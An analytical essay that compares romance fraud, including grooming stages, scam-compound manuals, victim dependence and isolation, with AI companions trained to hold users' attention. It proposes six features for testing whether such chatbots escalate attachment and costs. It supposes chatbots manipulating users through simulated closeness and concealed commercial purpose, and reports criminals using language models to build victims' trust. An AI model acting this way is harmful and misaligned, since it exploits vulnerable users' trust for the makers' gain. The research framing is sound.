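# Long-running romance fraud as a model for AI companions built to keep users engaged

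## Romance fraud, AI companions and the claimed likeness between them

In romance fraud, an offender fakes a romantic relationship to get money from the victim. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. Romance fraud is a crime and AI companions are legal consumer products, but the two are compared because a chatbot whose makers train it to hold people's attention might lead them through much the same sequence as a fraudster does, from warmth to reliance to rising cost, without anyone having planned it.

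### Romance fraud and romance baiting

*What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023), a review of 26 empirical studies, mentions the "Spanish prisoner" scams of the sixteenth century as an early case of romance fraud. According to the review, online romance fraud differs from other online fraud in that the offender deliberately creates an emotional bond or a sense of dependence.

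British authorities classify romance fraud as advance-fee fraud, in which a victim pays up front for something that never materialises. Carter (2024) objects to this classification in *The Language of Romance Crimes*, a study of real messages from thirty cases. Someone who pays for a non-existent holiday expects a holiday, but a victim of romance fraud is typically promised no goods or services and pays after a long period of contact, in the hope of getting or keeping a relationship that the offender built to obtain the money.

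Romance fraud differs from a one-off scam most visibly in how long it lasts and how many messages it involves. Shopping scams were the scams people most often reported from social media in 2025, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). In these, a person sees an advertisement, pays a seller who remains a stranger, and usually receives nothing. For the Associated Press report *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, Linderman (2026) followed a romance fraud victim for a year. Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days with a supposed soldier called Donnie, whom she never met or spoke to on the phone. The first message came in January 2025 and the first request for money in mid-February. By the end she had sent more than $90,000.

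Romance baiting, also called "pig butchering", is romance fraud that steers the victim into a fake investment. Many researchers avoid the second term as dehumanising. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of how language models fit into this crime, describes it as a hybrid of romance and investment fraud. Much romance baiting takes the form of a cryptocurrency investment scam, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how these scams usually proceed. Offenders make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon move the conversation to a messaging service. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a sham trading platform, which displays invented profits, and the offenders offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw, the offenders demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia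 run most of these operations, using trafficked people as forced labour.

Booth believed she was sending money to help a partner in trouble, whereas a victim of romance baiting believes they are investing money that is still theirs and is growing.

### How much people lose

Americans reported losing about a billion dollars to romance fraud in 2025, though the total varies by source. The FBI received 23,159 complaints in its "confidence/romance" category, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The category also covers people who thought they were helping a relative or a friend. It leaves out some romance fraud, because each complaint gets only one crime type and a case of romance baiting may well be counted as investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in the same year, and an unknown share of those losses began with a courtship.

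The FTC's numbers are higher. Linderman reports, from data the agency shared with the Associated Press, that more than 49,000 Americans lost $1.3 billion. In a consumer notice, the FTC (2026) said that losses had risen 22% from the year before, to "$1.48 million". That is evidently a misprint for billion, since in its analysis of social media scams the agency attributes $298 million to romance scams that began on social media alone. The notice also gives a loss of $2,020 "per person", which is presumably the median, since the mean would be about $26,500 on the Associated Press figures. If so, about half of victims lose $2,020 or less, while a minority lose very large sums.

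The two agencies' totals should not be added together, because the FTC's database includes the FBI's complaints. Both totals also leave out most victims. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. The agency estimated that fraud of all kinds may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, against reported losses of just over $12 billion. Romance fraud losses may not be underreported by the same factor, since people who lose $90,000 may be more likely to complain than people who lose $50. But Carter writes that some victims of romance fraud stay silent out of shame, or because they do not yet accept that there is anything to report. She cites an estimate that 15% of fraud victims in England and Wales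 report the crime, and she thinks the £31.3 million that UK victims are known to have lost to romance fraud in 2022 grossly understates the scale.

### AI companions and how they earn money

Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI are among the popular companion services and together have hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A Replika user shapes a single companion over time. Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many of them written by other users, and My AI is a chatbot inside a messaging app.

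Companion services commonly let people talk for free and charge for fuller access. My AI belongs to a company that earns most of its money from advertising, so it can bring in revenue by keeping people in the app. Both kinds of company have reason to watch retention, the share of users still using a product a set number of days after they started. In *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Noorily, a psychiatrist and a writer, say that the more bonded users feel, the more likely they are to "stay, pay, and return daily". The article is a commentary and gives no revenue figures. Any gym or newspaper that sells subscriptions has the same incentive, but companion services are unusual in putting a partner behind the paywall. Frances and Noorily note that many users of one online forum for people with AI partners report grief when a paywall or a change of features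 cuts them off from the partner.

Many people who use AI for company use general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. Before a trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Among these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used AI in these ways.

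The 33% includes both people who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad day and people who have a Replika spouse, and the comparison with romance fraud has little to do with the first group. It fits the 4% who come back every day better. Frances and Noorily report that roughly one adult in five in the United States has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. Their figure is narrower in that it covers only romantic use, but it doesn't measure how often or for how long people did this.

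Because so many people also use general assistants for companionship, the comparison has to be based on how a chatbot behaves rather than how it is marketed. The relevant behaviour is relationship-seeking, which means inviting a personal bond through, for example, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. Both general assistants and companion apps can behave this way.

### Six features to test

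Developers typically train AI models to win people's approval in brief, separate exchanges, but people then use the models for months. Kirk and colleagues warn that such models may learn to exploit human susceptibility to social connection. If so, the result could be staged escalation, in which each step of closeness or commitment makes a larger one easier to accept, even though nobody planned the sequence. Romance fraud has six features to look for in companion products: selection of susceptible people, trust built before any loss appears, growing dependence, weakening of outside ties, an eventual request, and a concealed purpose.

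Fraudsters select their targets, at least loosely. People who reported romance scams to the FTC described offenders who tailored their act to the target's profile. Booth was newly divorced and had just lost her job. It is disputed how much such circumstances matter. Carter accepts that bereavement or job loss can lower a person's resistance, but argues that the crime needs only a determined offender and a human being who receives the message. Most users of AI companions seek them out themselves. Researchers would need to find out whether susceptible people are over-represented among those who start using companions or those who keep using them, and whether the design or marketing causes this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of romantic AI companions, identifies emerging adults, roughly people in their late teens and twenties, as the heaviest users, and links this to an unusually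 strong drive at that age to form romantic attachments.

In romance fraud, the offender spends weeks or months building trust and closeness before asking for money, a process called grooming. An AI companion would match this feature if users grew attached while the product seemed free and faced the cost only afterwards. A clear price that users read before their first conversation would count against a match.

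Dependence means continuing to want an activity or relationship after the enjoyment has faded or when it does no good. Booth half knew for months that Donnie did not exist, but kept paying. Daily use of a companion is weak evidence of dependence by itself, since people also return daily to things that are good for them. The companion also has to be the cause, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and stay lonely for other reasons.

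A person's ties to friends and family can weaken because someone attacks them or because a new relationship takes up the time. When Booth's sisters and friends warned her, Donnie told her that these were the same people who had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. A chatbot could crowd out a user's friends without saying anything hostile about them, so it matters whether a study measured attacks on these ties or the loss of time for them.

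The ask is the request for money, or for another sacrifice, that the earlier stages prepare. Carter describes offenders who disguise it so well that victims offer the money and believe the offer was their own idea. With an AI companion, the request could be for a subscription, an upgrade, personal data, more time, or for the user to stay when they meant to leave. Every business asks its customers for something, so the test has to be whether the closeness leads users to agree, late in the relationship, to what they would have refused at the start.

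The remaining point of comparison is concealed purpose. A fraudster professes love but wants money. Users of AI companions generally know that the partner is software run by a company, but they may not know how far the company has chosen the software's replies to keep them using it.

### Alike in process, or alike in wrong

The claim that AI companions resemble romance fraud can mean two things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

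They may mean that the process is alike, with companions taking people through a similar sequence, by similar psychological means, into a similar state. This is an empirical claim that experiments, product audits and user studies can support or refute, and it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

People who compare the two may instead mean that the wrong is similar, that somebody does to users what fraudsters do to victims and deserves similar blame or legal treatment. This claim needs more support. Romance fraud falls under the UK offence of fraud by false representation, which, in Carter's paraphrase of the statute, involves a person "dishonestly and knowingly" making an untrue or misleading representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. Measuring users' attachment cannot settle whether anyone fits that description when escalation emerges from training, or whether a serious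 wrong can exist without such a person.

The claim about process and the claim about wrongdoing can each be true without the other. In an ordinary good friendship, two people build trust before asking anything of each other, grow closer, spend time together that they could have spent with others, and eventually ask for help with something like moving house. This sequence alone wrongs nobody. A company that hid a recurring charge in its sign-up screen would deceive its customers on the first day, without building a relationship first. Five of the six features are mainly about process. The sixth, concealed purpose, belongs to both claims, because hiding a motive helps get someone to go along and is also a large part of what makes fraud wrong.

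### Criminals who use chatbots

Criminals also use chatbots to commit fraud, a well-documented problem that is separate from both claims. The FBI warned in February 2026 that criminals were exploiting generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale, according to Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026). Scam compounds divide their work into modules, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* shows how this makes it easier to hand parts of the job to a language model. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with $893 million in losses. Those figures cover every type of crime, and a complaint needed only to mention AI to be counted, so they are of little use for measuring romance fraud in particular.

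In all these cases, a human offender uses the model to carry out a plan. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) presents a test of whether AI agents assist in manipulating people. It makes a useful distinction between research on companionship, which examines whether an AI system encourages attachment in its own user, and research on misuse, which examines whether the system helps its user manipulate someone else. Findings about misuse still have some bearing on companions, because an experiment in which a model plays the fraudster can measure how much trust a chatbot can earn through conversation. Such an experiment cannot measure what happens to that trust in a commercial product, where the instructions come from a company that wants subscribers.

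## How romance fraud builds trust before asking for money

Researchers usually describe romance fraud as a sequence of stages. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) reviewed 50 studies and found ten such models, ranging from a few steps to sixteen. In most of them, the offender makes contact, builds trust and then takes money. The trust-building part, called grooming, matters most for a comparison with AI companions because it consists almost entirely of friendly conversation.

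### Whitty's seven stages

*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) is based on interviews with 20 people aged 38 to 71, all but one of them living in the UK. The interviews typically lasted three to five hours. Sixteen of the interviewees had each lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt that they were victims. The fake relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

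In the first stage of Whitty's model, before the offender does anything, someone hopes to find an ideal partner. In the second, that person comes across a profile that seems to describe one. Invented men were often widowers with a child and a professional or military career, while invented women were typically students or nurses with little money. Some profiles contained few details, and victims imagined the missing qualities themselves.

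The third stage is grooming, a term Whitty took from research on child sexual abuse, where it means befriending a child to gain the trust that the abuse requires. Offenders gave victims what felt like a safe place to talk about their secrets and insecurities, and victims often revealed things they had told nobody else. Offenders also claimed to live abroad, which excused them from meeting. People who find each other on dating sites usually try to meet within weeks to see whether the person matches the profile. Without that check, an offender could keep writing for months, and chats every morning and evening became part of the victim's day.

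Whitty explains the resulting closeness using Walther's idea of a "hyperpersonal" relationship, one that grows more intimate online than it would have face to face. The sender chooses what to reveal, the receiver idealises the sender from that, and both concentrate on the messages and shut out their surroundings. Written messages can also be reread. Victims reported doing this continually, so a single affectionate email could affect them many times.

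Offenders and victims can talk many times a day. In her collection of real cases, Carter counts 1,134 exchanges in a month between one pair, more than 14,000 in six months between another, and more than 88,000 in eleven months between a third, or roughly 260 a day. Much of this resembles ordinary courtship, but Carter shows offenders using it to plant details they will need later, a technique she calls the "set-up". One offender told his victim that he had caught his fiancée cheating three weeks before their wedding. He asked for nothing then, but he could later cite the betrayal when asking the victim to prove her devotion by sending money. Offenders also make themselves seem the more vulnerable of the two by claiming to be bereaved or new to online dating, and some warn their victims about fraudsters.

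Towards the end of grooming, the offender may ask for a gift. If the victim sends one, the offender moves on to the "sting", Whitty's fourth stage, and asks for money, either in small amounts that grow or all at once for an invented crisis such as a hospital bill. If the victim refuses, the offender goes back to grooming and tries again later. In the fifth stage, the requests continue until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns of the fraud, usually from the police. By then, victims keep paying out of dependence as well as trust. In a sixth stage, which occurred in a few cases, offenders persuaded victims who had no money left to perform sexual acts on camera, and some then used the recordings for blackmail. The seventh stage is re-victimisation, in which the same offender returns with a new story or a different offender targets the victim.

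All 20 interviewees went through grooming, and Whitty argues that this stage determined who would lose money. After two weeks, one man broke off contact with a supposed partner who claimed to need money on a business trip to Nigeria. During the interview, it became clear that a second offender, supposedly in Romania, was also deceiving him. He believed in that relationship because the offender had waited more than a year before asking for money. The case suggests that knowing what a scam looks like gives little protection against a patient offender. But only four interviewees had lost no money, so Whitty could not rule out that they differed from the others in some other way, such as having less to spare.

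### What a small request does

In most of Whitty's cases, the offender started with a small request. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan give the example of a contribution towards a plane ticket. This tactic, the simplest form of staged escalation, exploits the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to later ones because they want to stay consistent. Whitty traces the effect to a 1966 paper by the psychologists Freedman and Fraser.

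The small request need not involve money. *A scammer's guide* (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025), a Reuters report, describes two handbooks that Philippine authorities seized from scam compounds. One advises offenders to give the target small tasks so that she begins to take instructions.

A small request can also help an offender find out who is willing to pay. Suppose an offender asks a hundred people for a £50 gift card, twenty send one, and those twenty later pay thousands. Sending the card may have made them more willing to pay, or they may have been willing all along. The offender profits either way, but the difference matters to anyone asking whether a series of small steps leads people to do things they would not otherwise have done. Interviews with victims cannot settle this. An experiment could, if researchers made the small request to only some people and then made the large request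 to everyone.

Some offenders skip the small payments. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had been talking to an offender for about a month when he invented an emergency, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. He had never asked her for money or a gift before, but he had asked what she wanted to do with her life and how much money she had, and she had told him. Telling him took considerable trust, so confidences may have taken the place of small payments in her case.

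Other offenders use the door-in-the-face technique, making a request that most people would refuse and then a more moderate one. One asked a man for about £2,000 for an airfare, and when he said he could not afford it, she accepted half. In a couple of cases the offender gave something first. A woman in Whitty's study received a huge box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear. The gift convinced even a sceptical friend that the man was genuine, and the woman started sending money.

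### Contact, trust-building and extraction

Organised romance-baiting groups divide this work among many people. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The study divides the fraud into three stages, called "Hook" (contact), "Line" (trust-building) and "Sinker" (extraction).

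Much of the work at the contact stage is screening. Workers send out large numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have texted a wrong number. In the first few conversations they collect the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. Their team then decides whether to continue, looking for people who have money and show signs of being easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, eagerness to connect and a lack of scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply, keep raising doubts or fail to form a bond. Under one of the handbooks in the Reuters report, they must give up on a slow responder by the end of the third day. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some selection happens even earlier, because people who answer a stranger's misdirected text are probably more vulnerable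 than those who ignore it.

It is disputed whether victims are unusually vulnerable. Carter may be right that anyone can fall for romance fraud, but victims could still be lonelier than average because offenders screen out people who would take longer to win over.

Workers spend weeks or months building trust. They message the victim every day, mirror the victim's interests and values, and invent stories about their own past. They usually pose as someone rich and self-made, who would seem not to need the victim's money. One trafficking survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the group chose partly because most men would not ask many questions about it. Workers bring up investing gradually, as advice from someone who has done well.

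Once a worker has won the victim's trust, senior staff take over to extract money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical infrastructure. The researchers pieced these numbers together from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. Other compounds may divide the work in different proportions, but the insiders agreed that extraction goes to senior specialists.

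A victim may be dealing with several people without knowing it. In *Initial Stages of Romance Scams*, Azhari (2026) describes playing along with two offenders for about two weeks each. After a few days, both asked to move to a "personal" number, where the English was weaker and the replies were shorter and quicker. Azhari concludes that different people had taken over, though the only evidence is this change in style.

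With the work divided this way, the person who builds the trust need not be the person who exploits it. A worker can be warm and attentive for weeks without asking for money and still prepare the victim for a later request. Companion products have a similar division, in which a chatbot supplies the warmth and a company sets the prices. The parallel is incomplete because the workers know what their conversations are for, even if many take part under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues also ran a seven-day experiment to test whether a language model could build the trust.

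Offenders start with small investments and then ask for more. The Australian Federal Police (AFP) and National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) published details of a script from a compound in the Philippines that set the first investment at 300 to 800 Australian dollars, after which the offender would press for larger sums. Offenders often let the victim withdraw some of the early profits that the sham platform displays. A cautious person might well try a small withdrawal before investing more, and its success gives them apparent evidence that the next payment is safe.

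### What the manuals teach

Training manuals show what offenders are trying to do at each stage. For *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) obtained 42 romance-baiting manuals from Telegram channels and analysed 26 of them, stopping when further manuals added nothing new. Their *Supplementary Material B. Overview of Scam Manuals* gives lengths from 1,446 to 125,540 words and lists 21 of the 26 as covering all three stages. The manuals refer to victims as "clients" or "customers". Nearly all of those that cover the whole fraud include instructions to find out the victim's age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles.

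The researchers listed the tactics in the manuals, compared them with 38 theories and models from psychology and communication research, and kept the seven that fitted best. Two are especially useful for understanding how conversation leads to payment.

Altman and Taylor's 1973 social penetration theory holds that people become close through gradual, mutual self-disclosure. They reveal more when the likely rewards, such as closeness or reassurance, seem to outweigh the risks. They start with subjects such as jobs and hobbies, then move on to family history, emotional struggles and long-term hopes. The theory compares this to peeling the layers of an onion, and one manual for offenders uses the same image in its advice on conversation. Manuals also tell offenders to answer questions as well as ask them, so that the conversation does not feel like an interrogation.

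Asyalı and colleagues find the fullest use of the theory at the contact stage, when exchanging everyday facts brings the two people closer and also helps the offender judge whether the victim is worth pursuing. Parts of the theory reappear later, for instance when an offender invents a past heartbreak and the victim responds with a real one. The exchange only appears mutual, since the victim gives true information in return for invented stories. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of research on romance fraud, calls offenders' accounts of their own lives "pseudo-self-disclosure".

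Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people come to regard an activity as their own choice, and stick with it, when it meets three needs: autonomy (the sense of controlling one's own actions), competence (the sense of being good at something) and relatedness (a meaningful connection with others). The manuals draw on this theory most fully during extraction. They tell offenders to preserve the victim's sense of autonomy by stressing that the decision to invest belongs to the victim. They also tell offenders to create a sense of competence by teaching the victim to trade, setting small profit targets and making sure the victim reaches them. One manual recommends a controlled mixture of wins and losses.

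The study's main example of relatedness is the fear of missing out on an opportunity that other people are taking. This seems a poor fit, since worry about missing a rising market is very different from a meaningful bond. A better example is the shared future, including a house and children, that the manuals instruct offenders to plan with the victim. The study classifies this under other theories.

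According to Spokoyny and colleagues, offenders commonly avoid asking for money and instead entice victims to ask whether they can invest. This appeal to autonomy helps explain why some victims believe that paying was their own idea.

Nobody wrote the manuals for researchers, so they are good evidence of what offenders intend. They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because workers may ignore them and victims may respond for reasons the theories do not cover. Self-determination theory is so broad that it would probably fit most successful persuasion, including good teaching. The match is more convincing where a manual uses a theory's own terms, as with the onion, or names the theory, as one manual does with Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Most of the manuals were for use on Chinese victims, and the researchers relied on translation software, with a native speaker checking the important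 passages.

Victims' accounts contain many of the same tactics. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, examined 2,570 victim narratives, 1,427 of which described how the offender built the relationship. In 291 of these, the offender began as a friend making casual conversation, and in 278 the offender won trust with personal stories, empathy and steady contact. In another 132, the offender promised loyalty or a committed relationship.

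### An illustration, week by week

The following invented case combines features of several real romance-baiting cases and scripts. Real frauds can move much faster or more slowly.

In the first week, a woman who calls herself Elena compliments Martin, a divorced surveyor of 56, on one of his online posts. They exchange a dozen short messages, and she screens him by asking about his age, work and routine. He passes because he owns his house, lives alone and replies quickly. She then suggests moving to a private messaging app, and he agrees because the request is small.

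By the second week, Elena and her target are writing to each other every morning and evening. She sends him photographs of her meals and her flat. She tells him about a fiancé who betrayed her, and he tells her about his divorce, which he rarely discusses with anyone. She mentions that she has made money in cryptocurrency, then changes the subject.

In week three they talk about living together. Martin asks how her investments work, and she offers to teach him. He puts in $400, watches it grow to $460 and withdraws all of it. Because the withdrawal works, he thinks he has verified that both the platform and Elena can be trusted.

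In weeks four and five, a more senior offender takes over Elena's account. Martin deposits $5,000 and then $30,000, while the platform shows steady gains and Elena sends him pictures of houses. In week six he tries to withdraw enough for a down payment on one of the houses, and the platform requires him to pay tax first.

Each of Martin's deposits was many times the one before, but the steps seemed small to him because each time he had a little more reason to trust her. Nobody ever asked him to choose between keeping $35,000 and giving it to a stranger.

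Spokoyny and colleagues recorded a real attempt that began in much the same way and then moved faster. They built a system in which a language model plays the victim, so they could capture an offender's messages as they arrived. The offender made contact on a social network and asked to change apps on day five, in only the twelfth message. Over the next five days the offender set up a daily routine and brought up Bitcoin, and by day twelve was pressing the supposed victim to install a trading app. The researchers ended the conversation after 28 days without installing the app. By then the offender had started expressing worry about the victim.

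### Where the stage models are weak

Most of what researchers know about grooming comes from people looking back on it. Some of Whitty's interviewees described events from a few years earlier, and nearly all of them knew by then that the relationship had been a fraud. Someone who has learned that a compliment was a tactic is likely to remember the relationship as planned, so hindsight may partly explain why the stages seem to follow such a neat order. Interviews also miss victims who don't come forward.

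*Making Sense of Scams* (2026) uses message records, which do not depend on memory, from 83 real conversations averaging 638 messages each. It examines the last 80 messages before the offender first asked for money, and measures alignment, meaning how closely the two people's messages matched in meaning and in their picture of the situation. Alignment held fairly steady for the first 60 of those messages, then fell over the last 20. If trust simply kept growing until the request, one might expect alignment to rise instead. Perhaps offenders start steering the conversation towards money shortly before they mention it, and victims do not follow at once. But the analysis left out every conversation with fewer than 80 messages before the request, so it does not cover the quickest frauds.

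The main problem for any model in which closeness builds slowly is that some frauds move quickly. Whitty herself writes that offenders declare their love very early, and one of her interviewees had fallen for the offender in less than two weeks. The National Anti-Scam Centre's description of how romance scams usually proceed begins with a fast emotional bond, or "love bombing". Beth Hyland, an American whom McPherson and colleagues interviewed, was engaged within weeks to a man she had met on a dating app, and sent him $26,000 after about six weeks.

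One of the handbooks in the Reuters report sets out a one-week schedule for the fraud. The offender is supposed to talk about investments by day two, try to establish a romance by day five and introduce the fake platform by day seven. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had used either handbook, but two former compound workers told Reuters that they had used seven-day scripts. The Australian authorities' script also has a daily timeline of up to seven days. The two offenders Azhari observed had not asked for money after about two weeks.

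Declarations of love can therefore come early, and in the seven-day plan the talk of investments comes even before the romance. The victim's losses, however, reliably come late. An AI companion that is affectionate from its first message could still resemble romance fraud if the user's losses also come late.

The rule that trust comes before a request for money is partly true by definition, because any contact before the first request counts as grooming, whether it lasts two days or two years. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note that most models assume the stages follow a fixed order, although studies show offenders returning to earlier stages when a victim resists. To find out how much grooming contributes to payment, researchers would have to compare successful frauds with those in which the offender was just as patient but got nothing. However, people who lost nothing have little reason to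 report the attempt.

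## How victims come to depend on the relationship, and what they lose

Many people receive an offender's opening messages and soon stop replying. To explain why others stay, researchers have looked for traits that make people susceptible, and have asked victims what the relationship meant to them and why they found it hard to leave.

### Who is susceptible

Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, surveyed 853 people who answered an email that a dating company had sent to more than 250,000 members, and 397 people from a support website for victims. Both groups filled in questionnaires on loneliness, sensation seeking, romantic beliefs and personality. Of the six traits the researchers expected to be linked to having fallen for a romance scammer, only romantic beliefs were. Specifically, the link was with idealisation, the expectation that a true love will be a nearly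 perfect partner.

Each extra point on the idealisation scale multiplied the odds of having fallen for a scammer by 1.11 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. Buchanan and Whitty consider this effect too small to be of much practical use. They probably understate it, because people's scores commonly differ by several points. In the first group, victims scored on average about half a standard deviation higher than non-victims. But romantic beliefs accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who had fallen for a scammer, and the scores of victims and non-victims overlapped so much that a dating site that warned only its most idealistic members would miss many victims.

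The lack of a link with loneliness is surprising, because insiders from scam compounds have described screening for lonely people. Perhaps lonely people are more likely to join dating sites, so victims there are no lonelier than other members. Someone might also be lonely and vulnerable for only a few months after a bereavement or redundancy, which a questionnaire completed years later would not pick up. Lazarus and colleagues note more generally that vulnerability changes over time.

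*Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2016), a larger survey, found a different set of traits. It compared 200 victims of romance fraud with 10,723 people who had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud, all from a UK online panel. Of the victims, 63% were aged 35 to 54. Victims were more impulsive than non-victims and scored higher on a measure of addictive disposition. They were also better educated and less kind, the opposite of what Whitty had predicted. The two groups also differed in sensation seeking, which had made no difference in the earlier surveys.

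The result on kindness shows how hard it is to separate causes from consequences. Respondents rated themselves on things like helping a neighbour in the past month and calling friends who were ill. Whitty suggests that victims may have scored low because the offender had isolated them from other people. The same doubt applies to any trait measured after the fraud, including loneliness.

Surveys also miss victims who do not know that they are victims. Buchanan and Whitty's two surveys included an answer for people who had been told they were being scammed but disagreed, and only six respondents chose it. Anyone who still believed in the partner and had heard no doubts would have answered "no" and been counted as a non-victim. If the most idealistic or most isolated people take longest to recognise a fraud, these surveys underestimate how much those traits matter.

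### Why it is hard to leave

People who score high on idealisation expect a partner to be completely loving, understanding and accepting. Someone who exists only in messages can seem to be all of these, because the victim never sees him tired, bored or rude. Walther described this idealisation in hyperpersonal relationships.

*The online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) uses the 20 interviews behind Whitty's stage model to study how the fraud affected victims. Many interviewees compared the relationship to therapy because they could talk about anything without feeling judged. One man said it had given him a more positive outlook and that he did not much mind losing the money.

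Whitty reports that victims often felt euphoric at first, then stressed and anxious as the fraud went on, and that many kept going in the hope of recovering the early feeling. Some called themselves addicted. Whitty notes that the term is contested, but she found several symptoms of addiction: the relationship became the most important thing in victims' lives, they wanted more and more contact, they suffered when messages stopped, and they gave up other activities. One victim, whom Whitty calls Judy, got an email every morning and chatted for about two hours every night. She worried during any gap until the next message arrived.

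Much of this is also true of ordinary infatuation. Dependence is clearest in the victims who continued the relationship after they knew that the partner did not exist.

People also stayed involved because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier commitments, the same wish that makes small first requests effective. A woman who has arranged a party to introduce her fiancé to her family will find it awkward to start doubting him. In the closely related sunk-cost effect, someone who has already paid a lot may pay a little more rather than accept that the earlier money was wasted. Whitty saw this among her interviewees, although they often hoped to secure the relationship rather than a financial return.

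She also borrows the idea of the near win from gambling research. A near win, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine, pays nothing but feels close to success, which may encourage the gambler to play again. In romance fraud, a victim might pay for the partner's flight and then hear that he has had an accident on the way to the airport. One interviewee, Pam, dressed up and spent £50 getting to the airport to meet a man who never arrived.

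The sunk-cost and near-win explanations both treat further payments as errors of reasoning, which may be unfair to victims. A woman who believes her fiancé is in hospital has a good reason to pay the bill, whatever she has already spent on his flight. To show that past spending or near wins in themselves had an effect, researchers would have to compare people who believed the story equally but differed in how much they had paid or how close they had come to a meeting. Whitty's interviews cannot provide that comparison.

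Victims often kept believing the offender despite contrary evidence. Many checked what they were told, but they relied on boarding passes and official letters that the offender supplied. One victim wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and the offender replied that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work. Whitty explains this continued belief with Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and may explain one of them away.

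### Secrecy and isolation

Most of Whitty's interviewees said they had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative during the fraud. One cut off a close friend who lived nearby because the friend thought the relationship was a scam. When she learned the friend had been right, she was too ashamed to say so and went without support she felt she could have had.

Offenders may encourage isolation, as Jean Booth's supposed soldier did when he turned her against her sisters. But victims can also withdraw without pressure. Whitty describes people who became so absorbed in the relationship that they shut out other contact, and who then focused intensely on borrowing money and finding ways to send it. Some people also hide a relationship because they expect disapproval. Whitty cites research by Lea, Fischer and Evans in which victims of other scams kept their involvement from family and friends,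 perhaps because they did not want to face their own doubts.

Embarrassment could isolate a chatbot's user too, on top of the time that the conversations take up.

### The comparison with coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour that one person uses to dominate another, usually a partner or relative. The UK's Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence. Carter finds that fraudsters and abusive partners use similar methods, such as isolating victims, demanding secrecy, encouraging victims to blame themselves and distorting their sense of reality.

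Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards (2018), as summarised by Lazarus and colleagues, made the comparison more systematically. They looked for nine types of psychological abuse, identified in earlier research, in the accounts of 21 victims of romance fraud. They found eight, including economic abuse, isolation, degradation and conditional affection. Pam's case, from Whitty's interviews, shows how conditional affection can work. Her supposed partner broke up with her, she wrote to protest, they got back together, and she sent the money.

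The comparison focuses on what the offender does. Carter objects that research on victims' susceptibility draws attention away from the offender and so encourages people to blame the victims.

However, finding eight types of abuse among 21 people does not show how common or severe each type is, and some of them, such as emotional withdrawal, also occur in unhappy relationships that are not coercive. An abusive partner may live with the victim and threaten violence, whereas a victim of romance fraud has usually never met the offender and can, in principle, block him. But three of Whitty's interviewees travelled to Ghana, where armed men held them for several days.

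Sorell and Whitty (2019) raise a different challenge by giving more weight to victims' own choices. Lazarus and colleagues summarise them as arguing that victims bear more responsibility for their losses the more they ignore evidence against the relationship. They make an exception for people in long or repeated frauds, who may no longer recognise such evidence because they have been groomed or have become addicted to the attention. The comparison with coercive control is also most convincing in those cases, so the disagreement is probably about shorter frauds.

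The comparison with romance fraud suggests checking AI companions for particular behaviours, such as making affection depend on the user's compliance. Heavy use alone would not be enough to show a similarity.

### Staying for the relationship

Whitty found that victims were mainly "chasing the relationship" rather than money, though some wanted both. The women who went to Ghana believed they were about to receive a large sum as well as a partner.

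Whitty's finding suggests that attachment can be enough to keep victims involved, and that the offender takes payments from them while they stay. A product that never makes a large request could therefore still create dependence. The comparison with AI companions would be weak if the prospect of profit kept victims involved, because companions offer users no profit.

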